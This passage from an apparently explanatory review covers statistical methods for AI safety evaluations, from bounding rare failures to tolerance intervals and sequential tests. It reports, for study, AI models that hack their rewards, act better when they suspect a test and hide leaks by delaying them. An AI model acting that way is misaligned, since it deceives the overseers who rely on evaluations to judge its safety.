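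If a developer will release only the best of several trained models, it is reasonable to use that model's result for claims about that model, provided the evaluator measures it again on fresh rollouts to remove the luck in the first measurement. For claims about a training method, Agarwal and colleagues argue that "train *N* times and keep the best" is a different method from "train once". Testing the first method means repeating the whole procedure, including selection, several times.

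In safety work, this kind of selection can hide how often a training recipe fails. Suppose 70% of runs learn to hack their reward. A developer who trains five models has an 83% chance of getting at least one that doesn't. That model may be safe to use, but presenting it as evidence that the recipe works would mislead anyone who trains with the recipe only once.

Selecting checkpoints by reward can also make a model less safe. In an environment with loopholes, the checkpoint with the highest reward may be the one that has learned to exploit them. Verma trained a search agent whose reward stayed at 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because it was collecting the parts of the reward that didn't depend on a correct answer.

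Researchers can introduce the same bias after training by choosing which metric to report. An evaluator who tests eight independent behaviours at the 5% level has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the significance level by the number of tests, as Colas and colleagues suggest, keeps that chance below 5% but reduces the power of each test, which is already low with three or five runs per recipe.

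## Estimating rare behaviour in a single trained model

A developer who releases one model needs to know how that set of weights behaves, so the estimate need not account for variation between training runs. Data are also much faster to collect, because a rollout usually takes seconds or minutes, while a training run can take days. But the behaviour may be too rare to appear in any test that is practical to run, and the test prompts are only a sample of those the model will receive.

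### What a test without failures can prove

As with training runs, the chance of no failure in *n* independent rollouts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the model's own failure rate. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model has no failures in 1,000 rollouts, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety benchmarks. A perfect result on AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, leaves a limit of 0.57%. A model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would get that perfect result 59% of the time. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million rollouts with no failures.

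The upper limit is higher when an evaluator watches for many kinds of failure at once. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) addresses this problem. If an evaluator checks for 20 behaviours and sees none of them in 1,000 rollouts, dividing the 5% error among the 20, as for multiple significance tests, raises the upper limit for each to 0.6%.

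Clustering also raises the upper bound. Suppose the 1,000 rollouts consist of 25 from each of 40 prompts. Rollouts of the same prompt tend to fail together, with correlation ρ. The usual correction divides the number of rollouts by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of rollouts per prompt. For ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 3.4, so the 1,000 rollouts count as 294 and the bound rises to about 1%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own failure rate. With the same numbers, that model gives about 0.6%. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the rollouts count as only 40 and the bound is 7.2%.

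Published results don't always make clear what the evaluators counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses for 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt. Kaur calculates an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. The share of responses matters more to users, but it is unknown because Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful responses. Independent trials can also be miscounted. An expert who tries a hundred attacks, each building on the reply to the last, has run only one independent trial.

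If an agent can retry a long task, the meaning of a clean record depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Evaluators often divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They calculate how many attempts at single milestones it can make in deployment before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed.

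The gap arises because retries help much more when progress is saved. If each milestone has a small success probability *p*, the chance of finishing within *B* attempts is about *Bp*⁴ when a failure erases all progress and (*Bp*)⁴/24 when progress is saved. Both figures rely on an assumption that the test can't check, namely that an agent in deployment is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before.

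### Intervals for a few hundred questions or fewer

When some rollouts do fail, evaluators usually calculate a 95% interval by taking the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this interval in *Position* on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

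Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval contains every rate that is compatible with the observed share, judged by the standard error that rate would imply. The Bayesian interval assumes that all rates are equally likely beforehand. After *k* failures in *N* questions, the updated distribution of the rate is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *N* − *k*), and the interval is its middle 95%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer both to the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is often wider than necessary.

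Coverage averaged over all true rates can hide what happens near zero, where most safety evaluations operate. Applying the four formulas to 100 questions and a true failure rate of 1% gives:

| Method | Interval after no failures | Coverage when the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% to 0% | 63% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 92% |
| Bayesian | 0.03% to 3.6% | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 3.6% | 98% |

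Nearly all the standard interval's misses come from tests without failures, where it shrinks to zero, as the t-interval does for a few good training runs. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals miss only when there are three or more failures, and then they overstate the risk. They are therefore acceptable for a safety evaluation even where their coverage is slightly low.

All four methods assume that questions are independent, so they fail when questions are clustered. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with several questions about the same passage. A standard error adjusted for clusters was still too small when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every test size.

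### The test set and the wider population

An interval also depends on whether the claim concerns the test questions themselves or the questions they represent. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report numbered AI 800-3, call these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. For *n* questions with *m* rollouts each, the squared standard errors are

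$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nm}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{generalized}} = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nm}$$

where σ_Q² is the variance of the true rate between questions and σ_W² is the average variance between rollouts of one question. The second formula has the same form as the one for training runs and rollouts, with questions in place of runs.

Suppose a model misbehaves half the time on 10 of 100 prompts and never on the other 90, so its average rate is 5%. With ten rollouts per prompt, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.5 percentage points for those 100 prompts and 1.6 points for the population they were sampled from. With 1,000 rollouts per prompt, the standard errors are 0.05 and 1.5 points. More rollouts can make the estimate for the 100 prompts almost exact, but substantially reducing the error for the population requires more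 prompts.

To estimate the standard error, evaluators often divide the standard deviation of the question scores by √*n*. NIST points out that this is valid for generalized accuracy but gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so the choice between the two measures can change a conclusion.

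To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models. In the simplest version, the probability *p*_ij that model *j* answers question *i* correctly follows

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j + b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0,\tau^2)$$

where θ_j is the model's ability and *b*_i is how easy the question is. Fitting all the language models together (22 of them, on three benchmarks) means that every model's answers help to estimate each question's difficulty. The resulting intervals were narrower than those from simple averages.

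The extra precision depends on the assumed normal distribution of *b*_i. That assumption may be reasonable for exam questions, but a safety test could include a few prompts that reliably make the model fail. These would form a separate cluster, which would be hard to detect from only a handful of failures.

### Repeating an evaluation of the same agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary when the agent and the tasks stay the same. They tested three language models on 500 software problems from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified, running each model with two scaffolds (the programs that give it tools) and at two temperatures. They repeated each of these twelve evaluations ten times, for 60,000 rollouts in total. The gap between the best and worst of ten repeats ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature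 to 0 did not remove it.

The model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the tasks with one scaffold, and the standard deviation between repeats was 1.5 percentage points. That is no more variation than ordinary sampling would produce. If every task had the same chance of success, 500 independent attempts would give a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and it would be lower if the chances differed between tasks.

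Rollouts of the same task diverge early. With the other scaffold, two of DeepSWE-preview's attempts typically first differed at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change a class called Paginator. Two attempts began with the same 93 tokens and then phrased the next step differently. One searched a single file at a guessed location and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Small differences grow in a similar way during training, but here the weights are fixed, so an unlucky rollout doesn't affect the next one.

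At the median level of variation, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine repeats of each, and a 1-point difference takes 36. These repeats make the comparison more precise for the same 500 tasks, not for software problems in general.

Averages over repeated attempts also hide how much results vary from one attempt to the next. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. For harmful behaviour, the chance of at least one occurrence matters most, because a user who wants a forbidden answer can keep asking.

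### Measuring the risk of one prompt

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful questions, without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most probable next token. With 10,000 sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

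Sampling 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity that makes refusals less likely. They sample *k* answers *x*ᵢ from the unsafe version and weight each by how much more or less likely it is under the real model:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

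Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. A harmful answer that is 100 times more common in the unsafe version gets a weight of 1/100. The estimate is correct on average, but a few large weights can dominate it, as they can in reinforcement learning updates. Angell and colleagues therefore chose the unsafe version to keep the variance low. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

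The smallest estimates are hard to verify. For one question, the method estimated Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer at 5 × 10⁻¹². Finding no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples would only show that the chance is below 3 × 10⁻⁴. The method also needs access to the model's weights, relies on another model to judge harm, and has so far covered only single replies from models without a separate reasoning stage.

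A precise risk estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk of a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each question 25 times, without trying to make it more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million for the original and 19% for the worst paraphrase. The worst of 25 is bound to be an extreme, but ordinary sampling also found harmful answers more quickly for the riskiest paraphrases.

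*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how rare a behaviour is across prompts instead. The method generates random prompts, keeps the tenth (or another fixed share) that produced the most severe behaviour, creates similar prompts from those, and repeats. If three rounds each keep a tenth and 40% of the final prompts cross the danger threshold, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.4, or 0.04%. As few as 200 evaluations were enough in the paper's tests, which covered excessively long or repetitive answers. The prompts are strings of tokens from an artificial distribution, so the probabilities can help to compare models but don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

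### Forecasting the worst prompt in deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the risks of individual prompts to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. The elicitation probability *p* of a query is the chance that a rollout for it shows the behaviour. They convert it to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which spreads out the tiny probabilities and rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large values, allows three basic shapes for the upper tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, in which the share *S* of queries that score above ψ eventually follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

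$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0$$

They fit *a* and *b* by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives the score that one query in *n* exceeds, and reversing the conversion gives its elicitation probability:

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of one in a million for the top 1% of queries and one in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. Then −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. The line implies the same factor for every further tenfold increase in *n*:

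| Number of queries | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The worst query in the test would almost never produce the behaviour, but the worst of a million would produce it about once in 15 rollouts. This forecast is sensitive to the slope. The worst of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour in 0.5% of rollouts if ψ rises a third more slowly than estimated, and in 4% if it rises a third more quickly. An error of that size is quite possible when the slope is fitted to ten points.

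Many small risks can also add up to a large one. With one rollout per query, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability that query *i* elicits the behaviour. For 100,000 queries with a probability of one in 100,000 each, that chance is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on generated queries that asked for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

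The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these tests also didn't measure the probability of harmful answers in general. They measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted three times in four that the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

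### When the tail changes shape

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate the sources of forecast error. Noise in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. Curvature can make it too high or too low, and it is too low when the real tail is heavier than the straight line. The forecast can also be far too low if deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test missed. If 0.3% of prompts are of this kind, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, but a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

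They found that forecasts were also too low on real prompts, for all 11 models. They took user prompts marked as toxic from the WildChat dataset and scored each by the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues had generated all their queries about a substance from one instruction, so their tests probably left out fewer distinct kinds of prompt.

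No forecasting method can predict the risk of a kind of prompt that has nothing in common with those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model so that its risk is easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large collection of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and train the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. A model could also reduce this error by becoming riskier. In one trial without a safeguard against this, the error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of failure rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore ignores any score that the training update would raise.

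In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model simply to leak less cut it by a factor of less than 6. In a navigation task with rare traps, the new method cut the error by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, which cut it by a factor of 15. Correcting both forecasts using earlier errors raised these factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary reinforcement learning. A version of the new method designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

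The approach needs training data on the scale of a deployment, so it helps mainly when a developer will make many later forecasts from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on models with at most eight billion weights, using the same kinds of tasks as in training. A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies per model. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none.

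### What the interval leaves out

An interval estimated for one model does not apply to the next training run or to prompts unlike those in the test. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 10,000 test prompts but 1 in 100 prompts in deployment. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of showing no failures, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3%, but the true rate in deployment is at least 1%. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmark prompts may be more like real attacks than like these queries, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

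Tests can also understate a model's failure rate if it behaves better when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in 95% of 1,000 rollouts, only the other 50 show how it behaves when it doesn't. If none of those 50 contains a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test is 5.8%.

OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reduces both problems. The company takes users' conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.1% of these simulated conversations, 5.4% of real ones, and nearly all traditional evaluations. The old conversations may still differ from what users will ask of the new model.

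AlgeriaTech News reports that the estimated rates of misbehaviour were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and by a factor of about 10 in the worst cases. The method can't reliably detect behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, behaviour at that rate would occur about 5,000 times.

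## Designing and analysing evaluations with few training runs

The best way to summarise ten training runs in one number depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. The interquartile mean drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommended it for comparing algorithms across many tasks, because outliers barely affect it and it is more precise than the median. They combined it with performance profiles, which plot the share of runs that score above each level, so that readers can still see the tails.

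The interquartile mean drops the best and worst quarters of runs, but in a safety evaluation the worst runs matter most. If fewer than a quarter of the runs fail, it excludes every failure, however bad. The false-statement detector of Choi and colleagues failed in about one run in five, but its interquartile mean would be about 0.97, the score of a typical successful run.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) raise the same objection in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. They saw rare catastrophic failures of deep Q-learning in nearly every environment they tried, including cases where agents had learned to jump off a cliff right away. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across collections of tasks, where it removes games that are trivially easy or almost impossible.

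### Summaries that keep the bad runs

Suppose that eight of ten runs end with a misbehaviour rate of 1%, one with 20% and one with 60%. Common summaries of these runs differ widely:

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| Median | 1% |
| Interquartile mean | 1% |
| Mean | 8.8% |
| Average of the worst fifth | 40% |
| Worst run | 60% |
| Share of runs above a 5% limit | 20% |

With so few runs, the evaluator can plot each one as a dot. A reader can then see both bad runs and calculate any of the summaries. Quantiles, such as the 5th-to-95th percentile range that Tanaka and Mahmood propose, become useful with more runs, since the most extreme 5% of ten runs is half a run.

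The average of the worst cases is also called conditional value at risk. Chan and colleagues apply it to the final results of all training runs, and separately to the rollouts of one trained agent. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the average of the worst fifth of an agent's repeated attempts at a task, along with the worst attempt and the share of attempts that clear a threshold. Evaluators should fix the fraction and the threshold before seeing the results, because choosing the threshold afterwards can make almost any recipe look acceptable.

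Measuring risk across rollouts doesn't show the risk across training runs. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to defend simulated computer networks, with 25 runs per setting and 1,000 test episodes per trained agent. They calculated the average of the worst 5% of rollouts, but used the interquartile range to measure differences between runs. Like the interquartile mean, that range can miss failures in fewer than a quarter of runs. A developer who plans to train such an agent once would also want the average of the worst of the 25 runs.

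A worst-case average is unreliable with few runs. In the earlier recipe, 10% of runs misbehave half the time and the rest never do, so the worst fifth of all possible runs misbehaves 25% of the time on average. With five runs, the worst fifth is a single run, so the estimate is either 0% or 50%, and it is 0% in 59% of studies.

### Tolerance intervals and the 59-run rule

A tolerance interval is a range that contains a chosen share of all future runs, with a chosen confidence. It describes how much runs differ, not how well the evaluator knows their average, so it doesn't shrink to a point as runs accumulate. Patterson and colleagues use 50 runs of a deep Q-learning agent to calculate a tolerance interval for 90% of runs at 95% confidence.

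A safety claim needs a limit only on the bad side. Each run has a 95% chance of avoiding the worst 5% of what the recipe can produce, so *n* runs all avoid it with probability 0.95^*n*. To push that probability down to 5%, the evaluator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

With 59 runs, the evaluator can be 95% sure that the worst one lies in the worst 5%, and therefore that at most 5% of future runs will be worse. The arithmetic is the same as for 59 runs without a failure, but this version needs no definition of failure. It also makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so heavy tails and separate clusters don't invalidate it. With fewer runs, the same reasoning gives a weaker limit:

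| Runs | Share of future runs that could be worse than the worst one seen (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) traces the method to a 1941 paper by Wilks. Nuclear engineers often use the 59-run version to analyse simulated reactor accidents, according to Hallee and Metzroth's *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (2017). Stricter versions need more samples. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) gives 299 samples for a limit that, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of outcomes exceed, and 459 for 99% confidence.

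The worst of 59 runs is a cautious estimate of the 95th percentile. In one of Hallee and Metzroth's tests, on a standard normal distribution, this estimate was 2.31, while the true percentile is 1.645. An evaluator can get a less extreme estimate by using the second-worst run as the limit, but that requires 93 runs.

The rule also doesn't show how bad the worst 5% of results can be. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) warns that the rule doesn't exclude rare violations of a safety limit. A second batch of 59 runs has an even chance of containing a worse result than any in the first, so the worst result in the first batch isn't an upper limit on how bad results can get.

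If the evaluator has defined success or failure, an interval for the share of successful runs is easier to interpret. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds per method and reports Wilson intervals for the probability that a new seed will reach the second phase of a task. When all 50 seeds reach it, the interval is 92.9% to 100%, and when none do, it is 0% to 7.1%.

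### Dividing a fixed budget

The standard error of a recipe's average misbehaviour rate depends on the numbers of runs, prompts and rollouts. With *R* runs, *P* prompts and *m* rollouts of each prompt per run,

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{BQ}^2}{RP} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{RPm} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{P}$$

Here σ_B² is the variance between runs, and σ_W² is the variance between rollouts of one prompt by one model. σ_Q² measures how much prompts differ in the misbehaviour they provoke across all models, and σ_BQ² measures how much models differ in which prompts they are weak on. The last term in the formula matters only for claims about prompts outside the test, and it cancels when an evaluator compares two recipes on the same fixed prompts.

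Ignoring the prompts, suppose the standard deviation is 0.10 between runs and 0.5 between rollouts within a run. One run with 10,000 rollouts has a true standard error of √(0.01 + 0.25/10,000), or 0.100. Five runs with 200 rollouts each have a standard error of √(0.01/5 + 0.25/1,000), or 0.047, which is less than half as large with a tenth of the total rollouts.

*Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) expresses the same limit as an effective sample size. Under the usual design-effect correction, any number of rollouts from one unit counts as at most 1/ρ independent rollouts, where ρ is the correlation between two rollouts from that unit. In this example ρ = 0.01/0.26, so rollouts from one model can give at most as much information as one rollout from each of 26 separately trained models.

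The units in their paper are prompts, and they derive how many rollouts to take from each when every unit has a fixed cost. The derivation also works for training runs. If a run costs *c*_run and a rollout *c*_roll, the best number of rollouts per run is

$$n^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{run}}}{c_{\text{roll}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_B^2}}$$

Suppose a run costs as much as 10,000 rollouts. With the same standard deviations, *n*\* is 500. If the whole budget is worth 100,000 rollouts, the possible designs include:

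| Runs | Rollouts per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,000 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.045 |
| 9 | 1,111 | 0.034 |

This budget allows at most nine runs, because ten would leave nothing for rollouts. An evaluator who only wants to count bad runs may need even fewer rollouts per run. If bad models misbehave at least 10% of the time, 50 rollouts from one have a 99.5% chance of including misbehaviour.

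Measurements in other settings also support using more training runs. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) tested agents in the survival game Craftax for 10,240 episodes per trained model. The standard error within each model was about 0.19, but the standard deviation between the three seeds was 0.57. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained an image generator 25 times and scored ten sets of images from each trained copy. The score varied 3.2 times as much between copies as between sets from one copy.

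Tuning and extra seeds both draw on the same limited number of training runs. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that a search over settings can find strong configurations well before it gives a stable ranking of algorithms. Extra seeds can't make up for a poor search. In a safety comparison, an evaluator who tunes the new recipe but leaves the baseline at its default settings could mistake the benefit of tuning for a benefit of the safety method.

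### A worked case with thirty seeds

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) estimated these variance components in XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent sees only part of a 7 × 7 map and has 32 moves to pick up a red ball. In a three-seed pilot, an agent with memory had beaten one without by 17 to 42 percentage points. The full study trained both agents on the same 30 seeds. Reveron-Fonseca fixed the seeds in a plan written before any run, and tested every saved checkpoint three more times with new random moves.

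The agent with memory succeeded 84.0% of the time and the agent without memory 58.9%, a gap of 25.1 percentage points (95% interval 20.8 to 29.5). Most of the variation in final success between seeds came from real differences between the trained agents, since the randomness of a single evaluation accounted for 16% of it with memory and 37% without.

A yes-or-no verdict was much less reliable. The study counted the task as "acquired" once success reached 75% at two checkpoints in a row, with 32 episodes at each. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variation in this verdict, and new random moves changed it for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Reveron-Fonseca then calculated how many paired seeds would detect a true difference with 80% power:

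| True difference | Seeds for final success | Seeds for the "acquired" verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 3 | 24 |
| 10 points | 11 | 93 |
| 5 points | 43 | 369 |

Testing each checkpoint three times instead of once would cut the 93 seeds to 46, but it would cut the 43 only to 36. The best remedy therefore depends on the metric. A label such as "this run hacks its reward" could be as noisy as the acquisition verdict if it comes from applying a threshold to a few dozen rollouts. In that case, more rollouts would be worthwhile.

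More seeds and more evaluations would not be enough to support claims about new maps. For the agent without memory, the variance between maps was 0.091. With 64 maps, that variance alone gives a 95% interval of about ±7 points, however many agents are available. A safety test with 64 prompts could have a similar limit on claims about new prompts.

Pairing the seeds doesn't seem to have made the comparison more precise. The standard deviations of the two agents' scores were 8.7 and 8.2 points, so the differences between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of 12.0. The reported interval implies that the paired differences also had a standard deviation of about 12.

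The large, well-measured gap was also misleading, because rewards in this task fall with time and a memory lets an agent count its moves. Reveron-Fonseca gave a memory-free agent of the same size the time as an input and tested both agents on 64 new maps, kept sealed until the analysis plan was final. The gap shrank to 3.3 points, far below the 15 that the plan required for a claim about memory. Running more seeds of the original comparison would not have revealed this problem. The study covers one task and small networks, so its seed counts won't transfer directly to language models. The 60 runs of the first experiment took only 6.5 hours on a laptop.

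### Tests that keep runs whole

A permutation test compares two recipes without assuming normal distributions:

1. Reduce each run to one number, such as its misbehaviour rate.
2. Calculate the difference between the two recipes' averages.
3. Reassign the runs to the two recipes in every possible way and recalculate the difference each time.
4. Take as the p-value the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

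A permutation test that reassigns whole runs between recipes keeps each model's rollouts together, so having many rollouts doesn't create false precision. As with rank tests, the smallest possible p-value depends on the number of runs. It is 0.10 with three runs per recipe, 0.029 with four and 0.008 with five. For paired runs, the test flips the sign of each pair's difference, and it needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level.

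The choice of unit determines what such a test can establish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses permutation and sign-flip tests that treat all answers to the same prompt as one unit. In the main experiment, removing certain directions from a model's internal activity during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Grouping by prompt accounts for similarity among answers to the same question, but not for variation between training runs, and the 27.7% comes from three training seeds. Seed noise is unlikely to explain so large a drop, but the same tests would give too much confidence in a small one.

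A random-effects model is more useful when runs fall into families. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, withheld the training signal for particular skills, such as how to respond to check in chess. They then restored it at different checkpoints and measured how much data the model needed to learn the skill. Their main analysis covers 312 continuations of 27 source runs. Continuations of the same source share a history, so the model gives each source its own offset *u*:

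$$y_{ij} = a + b\,x_{ij} + u_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *y*_ij is the result of continuation *j* from source *i*, *x*_ij is the explanatory variable and *e*_ij is the remaining noise. If the offsets account for half of the unexplained variance, the 312 continuations estimate an overall average only about as precisely as 50 independent ones would. NIST's mixed models handle prompts similarly.

Three or four runs are too few to estimate the variance of the offsets well, and the software may estimate it as zero. The model would then treat every rollout as independent again. It is safer to average each run to one number and analyse those numbers, which loses little information if every run has the same number of rollouts.

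### Adding runs until there is a decision

Evaluators naturally want to train a few models, look at the results and train more if the answer is unclear. If they apply an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches, they will get a false alarm about 14% of the time when the recipes don't differ. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) presents a permutation test that allows for repeated looks. The evaluator trains *N* models with each recipe and compares the observed difference in scores with the differences found after shuffling the scores between recipes. If the observed difference is large enough, the evaluator stops. Otherwise the evaluator trains another *N* models per recipe, up to a maximum of *K* batches. Each look uses about 1/*K* of the permitted 5% false-alarm rate, so the total stays below 5%.

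On a simulated running robot, AdaStop with four runs per batch and at most five batches distinguished two algorithms with 82% power, using about 12 runs of each on average. Colas and colleagues needed 15 for 80% power with ordinary tests. Mathieu and colleagues advise planning for at least 30 runs per recipe, although the test often stops much sooner. With one run per batch and at most three batches, AdaStop can never detect a difference.

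For small samples, AdaStop's error guarantee applies to the hypothesis that two score distributions are identical, not that their averages are equal. In one simulation, agent A's scores formed a single cluster, while agent B had the same average but scored far higher in 10% of runs. AdaStop declared a difference up to 20% of the time. A batch with none of B's rare high-scoring runs makes B's average look too low. If the scores were misbehaviour rates, AdaStop could rate a training recipe with rare bad runs as the safer one.

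A different method lets the evaluator stop after any run. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe describe it for prompts, but it also works for training runs. To support the claim that a recipe's average misbehaviour rate is below 10%, the evaluator starts with the number 1 and after each run multiplies it by

$$1 + \lambda\,(0.1 - x)$$

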